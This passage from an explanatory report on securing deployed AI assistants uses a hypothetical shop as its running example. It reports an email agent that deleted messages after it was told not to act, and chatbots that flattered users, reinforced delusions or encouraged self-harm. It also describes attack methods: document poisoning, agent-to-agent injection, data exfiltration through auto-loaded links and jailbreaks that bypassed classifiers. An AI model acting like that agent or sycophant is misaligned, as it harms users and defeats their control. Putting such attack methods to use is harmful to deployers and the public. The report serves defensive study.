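The list is better for checking a finished map than for drawing one, because its entries are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is a method of attack, disclosure is a result, the supply chain is a place where attacks enter, and excessive agency is a design mistake. Misinformation can harm people even without an attack.

The ranking also needs some caution because prompt injection's first place rests on expert opinion. OWASP combined practitioners' opinions with records of thousands of incidents, and on the records alone prompt injection would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the incident records can't confirm it.

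Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has better support. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity supports the project, but his advice to limit what a fooled agent can reach fits the shop's map, where adding two exits tripled the number of paths.

OWASP (2025) published the companion list for agents in December 2025. Its risks include rogue agents, which Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes as compromised agents that act against their original purpose. The language model list is enough for the shop while its assistant only talks, but the shop needs both lists once the assistant can issue refunds.

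### What sorting by layer shows

Chu's survey divides an agent into seven layers: the model, its planning, its memory, its tools, its dealings with other agents, the outside components it depends on, and the logs and oversight used to hold it accountable. Chu objects to sorting attacks by type because attacks with the same label can need different defences.

Chu then compares the layers with OWASP's labels for five documented attacks, three of which are labeled prompt injection. One of the three planted documents in a library that an AI system searches, so the system needs controls on who can add documents. Another spread from agent to agent, so the agents need a way to authenticate each other's messages. The third used text computed to defeat a model's safety training, which is a weakness in the model itself. A team that installs a filter on its chat box and considers prompt injection handled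 has protected at most one of these places.

In the other two attacks, an email connector copied messages to an outsider, and a project file could run code through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Both were labelled "insecure plugin design", although one requires checking a supplier's component and the other requires isolating what a tool returns. OWASP's 2026 list does not include that label, so this part of the criticism applies to an older edition.

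Chu also offers a proof that a control at one layer can't detect an attack at another. It assumes that the control reads only its own layer's data and that the attack puts hostile material only in a different layer's data. The control's input is then the same with or without the attack, so the control can't improve the chance of detection. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, which real systems often don't meet. For example, once an assistant retrieves a poisoned document, the text becomes part of the prompt, where a filter that scans the whole prompt can read it. Chu accepts that the result doesn't apply to controls that read several layers. The practical lesson is to check which control reads the data on each path.

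Liu and colleagues distinguish where an attack enters from how it works. Suppose a delivery robot turns the wrong way at a sign. If an attacker put up a real sign and the camera read it correctly, the robot's mistake was to treat the sign as a command, and better perception would not have helped. If the attacker instead distorted the camera's image, the robot's perception failed.

For each attack, they record the first point the attacker corrupts, the method, the parts of the system the attack then passes through and the final effect. They sort these first points into twelve surfaces, which range from training data and user instructions to the network and the motors. If a planted review triggered refunds, the shop would file the attack under reviews, not refunds. Otherwise, a team might blame each incident on the tool that did the damage and never look at where the attacker got in.

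Kim and colleagues organize their survey around seven design choices, each on a scale from rigid to flexible, so it is useful before a system is built. Outside data, memory and third-party tools give attackers more ways in. Access to sensitive data, the ability to act and a richer user interface make a successful attack worse. The shop's second stage mainly adds ways in. The third stage most needs a new ranking before launch because it mainly increases the damage an attack can do.

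Their survey also distinguishes planted instructions from planted data. An attacker might supply a false payment value without writing anything that looks like a command. A team that marks an entry as safe because it contains only facts and figures would miss this attack.

### What researchers have studied least

Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid by layer and by the delay before harm. Some papers fit more than one cell, so there were 144 assignments. Only 9 of these, or 6.3 per cent, concerned slow or dormant attacks on the top three layers: coordination between agents, outside components, and governance. Those attacks cover 6 of the grid's 28 cells. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another or lie dormant in a model's weights.

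Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots and similar systems. The table compares the two surveys where their categories roughly match.

| Part of the system | Chu: share of 144 assignments | Liu and colleagues: share of 58 attack records |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and actions | 19% | 50% |
| Memory and retrieved text | 17% | 3% |
| Other agents or robots | 10% | 7% |
| Outside components and suppliers | 8% | 28% |

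The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Chu also counts papers on defences and a record in the robot survey can fall under several surfaces. Even so, memory is a well-studied target in software agents, while only two records in the robot survey cover it. Communication between agents gets little attention in either survey.

Defences for robots are also uneven. Of 61 defence records, 46 cover the interface where the model's output becomes an action, while 2 cover the network and the software that connects the robot's parts. Liu and colleagues warn that a final check on actions may stop a dangerous movement without detecting that somebody has poisoned the robot's memory.

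Paper counts measure researchers' attention, not the likelihood of an attack, as Liu and colleagues point out. Chu coded the other survey's papers alone and doesn't claim that any cell is accurate to better than one paper. The search also mostly missed security conference talks and company advisories, so an attack with few papers may still be familiar to attackers. A team that finds a thinly studied surface on its map shouldn't rank it lower for that reason, but should expect fewer ready-made tests and defences and allow more time to devise its own.

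### Errors that leave points off the map

A common error is to trust a document because it is in an internal system. The shop might let suppliers edit product descriptions in a shared folder, and its order database contains delivery notes that customers typed. Once the assistant reads those notes, the shop has a fourth untrusted entry and twelve paths instead of nine. In an experiment that Chu cites, just five planted documents in a collection of more than 10,000 corrupted the system's answers to targeted questions over 90 per cent of the time.

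Teams also forget logs. A conversation log may contain the same addresses and order details as the database, but with looser rules about who can read it. Kim and colleagues include logging among the ways agents leak personal data. Logs can also give attackers a way in. If the shop uses a second AI model to summarise each day's conversations, whatever an attacker typed into the chat box also reaches that model.

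A chat window can add an exit that is easy to miss. If it loads images or links automatically, the customer's device contacts whatever web address the model wrote, and that address can contain private data. Kim and colleagues describe attackers using such automatic requests to get information out. With such a chat window, the shop would have four exits, even though its assistant has no new tool.

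The system prompt can leak. SC Media reports that OWASP tells developers to assume outsiders can discover hidden instructions and to keep passwords and access tokens out of them. OWASP also warns against relying on those instructions alone to control what each user may do. For example, if a sentence in the system prompt is the only safeguard against improper refunds, an attacker can still reach the refund tool.

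Finally, the map may leave out AI tools that staff use without approval. For example, an employee might paste customers' emails into a personal chatbot account to draft replies faster. Personal details then leave the shop by a route nobody has listed, and anything a stranger planted in those emails reaches a model whose settings the shop doesn't control. Network records and expense claims can reveal some of these tools, but asking staff what they use, without threatening to punish them, will probably reveal more.

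## Protecting people when nobody is attacking

Even if the shop blocked every path on its map, its AI assistant could still tell a customer that it is safe to mix two cleaning products that are dangerous together. The customer is allowed to ask, the question contains no hidden instruction, and the answer goes only to the customer, so access controls and filters that look for attacks would not stop it. The shop needs other controls that make bad answers rarer, catch some of them in time, or reduce the harm they cause.

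### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, suggested that people eat rocks and use glue to stop cheese sliding off pizza. Rescorla mentions these errors while discussing false medical information, and notes that nobody intended them. Most readers would have spotted them, but an error such as a wrong deadline is harder to spot because it looks plausible.

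Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resemble what voters type. They collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have made somebody miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

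One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In an example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Even if Anthropic is right, deployers still have reason to worry, because a product like the shop's assistant would normally reach the model through the developer interface too.

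Other tests, which used different questions and definitions, found higher rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error. In September, Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may contain no false statement, so we can't tell from the three figures whether chatbots improved during the year.

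Voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, so a chatbot can get them wrong even when nobody is attacking it. Attackers can make this problem worse. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes how they can influence chatbots on topics where reliable information is scarce.

### Flattery, delusions and self-harm

A model can harm users by telling them what they would like to hear instead of what is true or useful, a tendency called sycophancy. It does little harm when a customer asks whether a pair of shoes looks good, but it can be dangerous when a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Rescorla lists cases in which chatbots reinforced users' delusions over long conversations or encouraged users to harm themselves.

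OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show such signs. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the rates had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These estimates include everyone who shows the signs, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

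Several families have sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes Character.AI's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". On October 14, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and age checks. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that their filing was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale. WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with one teenager's family, but neither a settlement nor a bankruptcy decides whether the chatbots caused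 the deaths.

OpenAI faces similar claims. By February 2026, a court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerged in court.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died by suicide. Her case shows that a chatbot may be the only place where anybody could notice a warning sign, though it doesn't establish what the chatbot contributed. Because she was an adult, protections for minors would not have covered her.

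### An agent that lost its instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems behave as people intend, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent started deleting messages anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

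Yue had tried the same arrangement on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Her real inbox was larger. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task grows too long, the program around the model condenses the earlier part to make room. Yue said her instruction was lost during this step, called context compaction. Testing on a small inbox couldn't reveal the problem if the emails never filled the available space.

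Reports of the damage differ, though all of them rely on Yue's own account. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails and Goldman at the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

Rescorla argues that a harmful action like this has the same cause as a harmful answer, namely bad text from the model. But agents produce more text per task, which gives errors more chances to occur. Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, saying that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors are independent, the chance of completing all 20 steps correctly is

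0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so about 64 per cent of runs would contain at least one error. Even with 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, 2 per cent of runs would contain one. If the shop used its assistant for a thousand such tasks a month, about 20 would go wrong somewhere.

Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the prompt, and it was lost with the rest of the old text. A confirmation step in the software or a limit on the agent's access would have survived. The shop can also make mistakes easier to undo, for example by having the refund software hold each payment for a day. Staff should be able to stop the assistant from wherever they are. Tests should use order histories as long as the longest real ones.

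### Training the model's behaviour

Training can make harmful answers less common in every conversation, including those that no filter would flag. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. It estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in real use by 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and self-harm and by about 80 per cent in those about emotional reliance.

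OpenAI also tested the models on cases it chose because they were likely to produce bad responses. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, according to automated grading, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. In a separate comparison of 630 responses, clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI defined the intended behaviour, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore depend on who graded the responses.

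Anthropic published results for its own models in late 2025. They show how much a score depends on the length of the conversation:

| Test on suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

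The percentages are shares of appropriate responses. The three models score almost equally on single messages, but Opus 4.1 responded inappropriately in 44 per cent of longer scenarios, so a buyer who saw only the single-message row might wrongly think the problem was solved. In the third test, the model has to continue a conversation that may already have gone wrong, and it processes the earlier replies as its own.

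Sycophancy has been harder to correct once a conversation is under way. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, the newer models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But when continuing older conversations that might already be sycophantic, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10 per cent of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37 per cent of the time. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to training Haiku to push back more, though testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. Both companies have since released newer models, so these scores are more useful for deciding which tests to run than for choosing a chatbot.

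Some risks are visible only across several messages. A question that seems harmless may mean something different after earlier signs of despair, perhaps in another conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50 per cent after OpenAI's updates, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how many responses are still unsafe. A 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent of responses unsafe, or from 64 to 96 per cent, which leaves 4 per cent.

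Rescorla doubts that training can remove harmful content entirely, because human experience is too varied, developers can't easily change one behaviour without affecting others, and they train models to give users what they want.

### Grounding answers in sources

Retrieval can ground a model's answers in documents such as an official list of deadlines, but an answer with citations can still be wrong. The products in the voting test gave 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer, and still made the errors described above.

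When a search finds nothing useful, a chatbot may answer anyway. The Columbia Journalism Review published a test of eight chatbots with live search, which were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer accurately and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Users may also find the sources hard to check. In the voting test, only 15 per cent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

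In early 2026, Google replaced some of its written summaries with lists of links. This removes the risk that the model will misstate a rule, but the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found that the lists offered no guidance and did not consistently recommend official state sources. Users have to find the right page and interpret it themselves.

The shop has an easier task because it knows what it sells. When a customer asks about mixing or swallowing a product, ordinary software could display the manufacturer's warning word for word, or a fixed message saying to contact the manufacturer if the shop has no warning on file. The model would only have to recognise the type of question. It will sometimes fail at that too, so the shop may also want a classifier to check the answers.

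### Rare harms and false alarms

A classifier is a separate program that labels text as acceptable or not. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations contain a harmful answer, which makes 100. A classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

correct flags = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

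The classifier is accurate by most standards, yet more than nine out of ten flags are wrong because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The problem is worse for individual messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at that rate fewer than one in a hundred flags from the shop's classifier would be right.

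A manager at the shop who simply counted the 1,094 flags might conclude that 1.1 per cent of conversations were harmful, eleven times the true rate. For the same reason, OpenAI cautions that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can change its published estimates considerably.

At five minutes per conversation, reviewing 1,094 flags takes about 91 hours a month. The shop could make the classifier stricter or add a slower, more careful second check on flagged conversations. In the table, the stricter version is assumed to catch 80 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 0.2 per cent of the others. The second check is assumed to keep 90 per cent of correct flags and 10 per cent of false alarms.

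| Arrangement | Harmful conversations found | False alarms | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 999 | 9% | 91 hours |
| Stricter classifier | 80 | 200 | 29% | 23 hours |
| Classifier and second check | 86 | 100 | 46% | 15 hours |

In this example, the second check is better than the stricter threshold in every column, though it still misses nine harmful conversations that the first classifier found. The gain would be smaller if both programs made the same mistakes, as two similar models might.

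Besides confirming or dismissing each flag, reviewers can look for patterns. If 60 of the 95 harmful answers concerned the same drain cleaner, correcting its product page would prevent more harm than reading next month's flags. Reviewers can also sort the flags by urgency, putting a customer who may already have mixed two chemicals ahead of a rude joke. Their decisions give the developers examples for improving the classifier. Because reviewers will also read nearly a thousand harmless conversations, the shop should hide customers' names and addresses from them.

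Reading the flagged conversations can't show what the classifier missed. In the first arrangement, five harmful conversations remain among the 98,906 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would have a 5 per cent chance of containing any of them. To estimate the miss rate, the shop has to run the classifier on conversations already known to be harmful.

The action that follows a flag should depend on how often flags are wrong. If a system wrongly flags 999 harmless answers, adding "check the label before using these together" to each one is a minor nuisance, but closing 999 customers' accounts would be a scandal.

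### When a user may be in crisis

Companies apply the same reasoning to conversations about suicide. On Anthropic's website, a classifier checks for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide. When it detects either, the site displays a banner with helplines and other human support. A novelist who doesn't need the banner loses very little by seeing it, so the company can show it often.

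OpenAI (2025) describes another automatic response, in which ChatGPT moves sensitive parts of a conversation to a model that handles them better. Alerting another person is more intrusive, and OpenAI adds human review before it does so. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the process:

1. An adult user names another adult, who has to accept the role.
2. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and encourages the user to reach out first.
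3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short notice that includes no chat transcript.

Human review removes many false alarms before they reach a friend or relative, but an hour's wait can be too long in an emergency, so the automatic response still has to be good. Users must also set the feature up themselves, which NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

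Independent tests are important here because chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways (Partnership on AI, 2026). In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources and continued to do so when they pushed back or changed the subject. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that ChatGPT's parental alerts had not worked as promised. Offering helplines in a conversation and alerting someone outside it depend on different parts of the system, so a team has to test both.

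If one conversation in 10,000 included signs of a crisis, the shop would have ten such conversations a month. In each one, its assistant could stop discussing products, show a local helpline and offer to connect the customer with a member of staff. The shop doesn't need its own clinicians for this, but it should write the response in advance and have somebody qualified check it.

### Age checks and limits for minors

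Parental alerts, stricter content rules and limits on companion chatbots work only if the provider can tell which users are minors. Anthropic requires users of its Claude website to be 18 or over, but relies initially on their own declaration at sign-up. If a user later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and the company closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In late 2025 it was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. It published no accuracy figures for these checks, so outsiders can't tell how many teenagers they miss.

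False alarms matter here too, although minors are more common than crises. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 5 per cent of them under 18, and an age detector that catches 90 per cent of minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. It would flag 4,500 minors and 4,750 adults. Almost half the flags would be right, but the wrongly flagged adults would need a way to prove their age.

If the company asks flagged users for identity documents, it creates a collection that thieves will want, so the safety control adds to the attack surface. A gentler approach is to apply the stricter settings to everyone the detector flags and ask for proof of age only from those who object. The 500 minors the detector misses would still get the adult version, so that version must also handle a crisis well.

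### Leaving the judgement to users

Some people would argue that users should judge a chatbot's output for themselves, as they do with newspapers and search results. Heavy protection also has drawbacks. In the voting test, 32 per cent of questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. A ban on election answers would also take away a tool that can leave people better informed. In an experiment by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, people who used a chatbot about ballot measures answered detailed questions 18 per cent more accurately and 10 per cent faster than people with a traditional voter guide.

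The argument works well for choices that users understand and can easily reverse. The shop has no reason to hire reviewers to catch bad advice about shoe colour.

It works less well when checking the answer means doing the whole task again. A voter who asks for a deadline can check the answer only by finding the official deadline. In a study of nearly 1,000 answers, States United Democracy Center (2026) found that AI products directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Rescorla adds that people may accept a chatbot's direct answer as authoritative more readily than a list of search results.

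Warnings can help users judge answers, but a general notice that AI makes mistakes appears beside every answer, so it doesn't show which ones to check. A specific warning is better, such as the manufacturer's warning and a link to the full safety sheet, which the shop could show next to an answer about bleach. OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions, though these don't correct anything the chatbot has already said.

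Illness may have damaged the judgment of a person with delusions, and a child may not have developed that judgment yet. Yue, an expert, had explicitly kept the decision for herself, but the agent acted before she could make it. If a customer mixes two cleaning products on the assistant's advice, the fumes will also reach other people in the house, who never saw the answer.

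## Defending against hostile users

A hostile user has ordinary access to an AI system and tries to make it do what its owner forbids. The right controls depend on what the user wants. A filter that flags questions about nerve agents will not flag a rival company copying a model's programming skills, because each of the rival's questions looks like an ordinary customer's.

| What the user wants | Example | Who is harmed | Main controls |
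|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | An explicit image of a real person | People outside the conversation | Refusal training, classifiers, account checks, restricted access |
| The model's abilities | A rival trains its own model on the answers | The model provider | Detection of patterns across accounts |
| Confidential data | Another customer's order | Other customers and the owner | Keeping the data out of the model's reach |
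| Free computing or disruption | Thousands of long questions that use up the budget | The owner, and customers who get no answer | Limits on rate and spending |

Model providers provide most of the defenses against users who try to get forbidden content or copy the model. A deployer such as the shop must protect its own data and budget.

### Refusing requests that would harm others

A model that can explain how medicines work can often explain how poisons work too. Rescorla points out that harmful answers are similar in kind to legitimate ones, so a model will normally try to provide them unless its provider takes special measures. The two main measures are training the model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs.

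In refusal training, which is part of fine-tuning, developers show the model forbidden requests paired with refusals. They add similar but harmless requests paired with useful answers, so that the model still answers a nurse who asks about overdoses. The training makes forbidden answers less likely, but the model keeps what it learned from its original training data, and a jailbreak makes those answers likely again. Some jailbreaks are simple enough for people without technical skills to use. Rescorla doubts that providers can make jailbreaking hard in the near future, if ever.

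The filters are an input classifier, which reads the request, and an output classifier, which reads the answer. Because they are separate from the model, they may still stop a request that gets around the model's training.

These controls matter most to people who aren't in the conversation. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made explicit images from people's photos. The people in the photos had no settings to change, and some may not have known about an image until others had seen it. The users got what they asked for, so a company that judged its product by user satisfaction would have seen little wrong. An image tool also can't check whether the person in a photo has agreed, so the safest rule is to refuse all explicit edits of real people's photos, even though this prevents a few users from making legitimate edits of their own pictures.

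### How well Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic has published detailed results for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous, because a novice would need help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

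They built the classifiers in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what isn't. For example, explaining school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals isn't.
2. A model without refusal training generated requests and answers for both kinds of content.
3. Software added variety by translating and rewording these examples and applying known jailbreak techniques to them.
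4. The researchers trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, along with harmless text that reduced false alarms.

The output classifier rescores the answer after every token, so the system can stop the answer partway through. The researchers can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, offering up to $15,000. The testers had ten forbidden questions and spent more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One report looked like a success, but the tester had benefited from an error in the surrounding software, which let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

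The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. The researchers then trained a more practical version to guard against requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the system refused from 14 to over 95 per cent. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The long human test was of the prototype, and these small increases were measured on the later version, so the study doesn't show that a single system achieved both results.

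Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor. Attackers had found ways to make a question and its answer each look harmless on its own, so the new design checks the answer together with the question. This alone would have raised the classifiers' cost by half, so the researchers put a much cheaper check in front:

1. While the model produces an answer, a "probe" scores it. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the model has to compute anyway.
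2. About 94.5 per cent of traffic gets a low score and needs no further check.
3. The remaining 5.5 per cent goes to a separate classifier that reads the question and answer together.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. A false alarm from the probe does little harm, because it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than a pair of ordinary classifiers does.

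The next table compares four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Classifier cost, relative to the 2025 design | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
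| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new design saves a lot of compute, although the "40x" in the paper's summary compares it with the second design, which uses the most compute. The new design explains little of the drop in refusals. A service with 100,000 requests a month would refuse 380 at the rate that Sharma and colleagues reported and 50 at the new rate, but it would refuse only 73 with the version of the 2025 design in the table.

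The evidence on robustness is also thinner than the rates suggest. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final design and found one serious jailbreak. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. If attempts were independent and the final design were no better, there would still have been a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the third design, but outside experts later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

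A successful jailbreak may still make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak techniques to Claude Opus 4 and gave it difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one technique and to 32 per cent with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

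On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection for Fable 5: training it to decline dangerous requests, running classifiers during each conversation and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards.

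Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers unlocks only those requests and not the dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate people with legitimate work.

Routing blocked requests to another model makes false alarms less frustrating for users. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer whose request was harmless still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and an attacker gets only what the older model can provide. This works only if the older model is safe enough to answer requests that the newer one is not allowed to answer.

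Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both versions. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

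Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30. This is mostly Anthropic's account, though the company reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

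The dispute was partly about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to judge that. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find or obtain it

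The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. A phrase that got the shop's assistant to issue refunds on the first attempt would score high on the third. It would also score high on the fourth once someone posted it online.

### Checking who is asking

An engineer who wants to fix a software flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it may ask a model the same question in the same words. Account checks give the provider other evidence, such as a verified employer. Giving Mythos 5 only to known partners is a strict form of this screening. A provider can also offer intermediate tiers where verified professionals face fewer refusals.

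Any account tier with special privileges attracts people who pretend to qualify. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes stronger checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, because people most often used these categories to set up fraudulent accounts.

Providers also ban accounts they catch, but a banned user can go to a competitor. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it increasingly finds misusers working with several companies' models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Each company then sees only part of the work, and that part may look harmless. Sharing information about banned accounts helps, but a mistaken ban would then follow an innocent person from one service to the next.

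### What labels can do afterwards

Some forbidden content will get past all of these controls. A provider can label its model's output with a visible notice, a record of origin in the file or a hidden watermark. Like text watermarks, these labels mainly identify content from people who aren't hiding its origin, though they may also help the provider trace an image to the account that made it.

A missing label doesn't prove that a person made the content, because some models never add one. Rescorla writes that nobody can reliably detect much of the malicious content that AI generates. Some detection is possible for child sexual abuse material, he writes, but even that is imperfect. He sees more promise in helping honest sources prove where their material comes from. For instance, a news agency could digitally sign its photos so that readers could verify that they came from the agency.

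Labeling content as AI-generated also doesn't prevent harm that doesn't depend on deception. An explicit fake of a real person still humiliates that person when it is labeled, and a watermark doesn't make instructions for building a weapon any less usable.

### Copying a model through its answers

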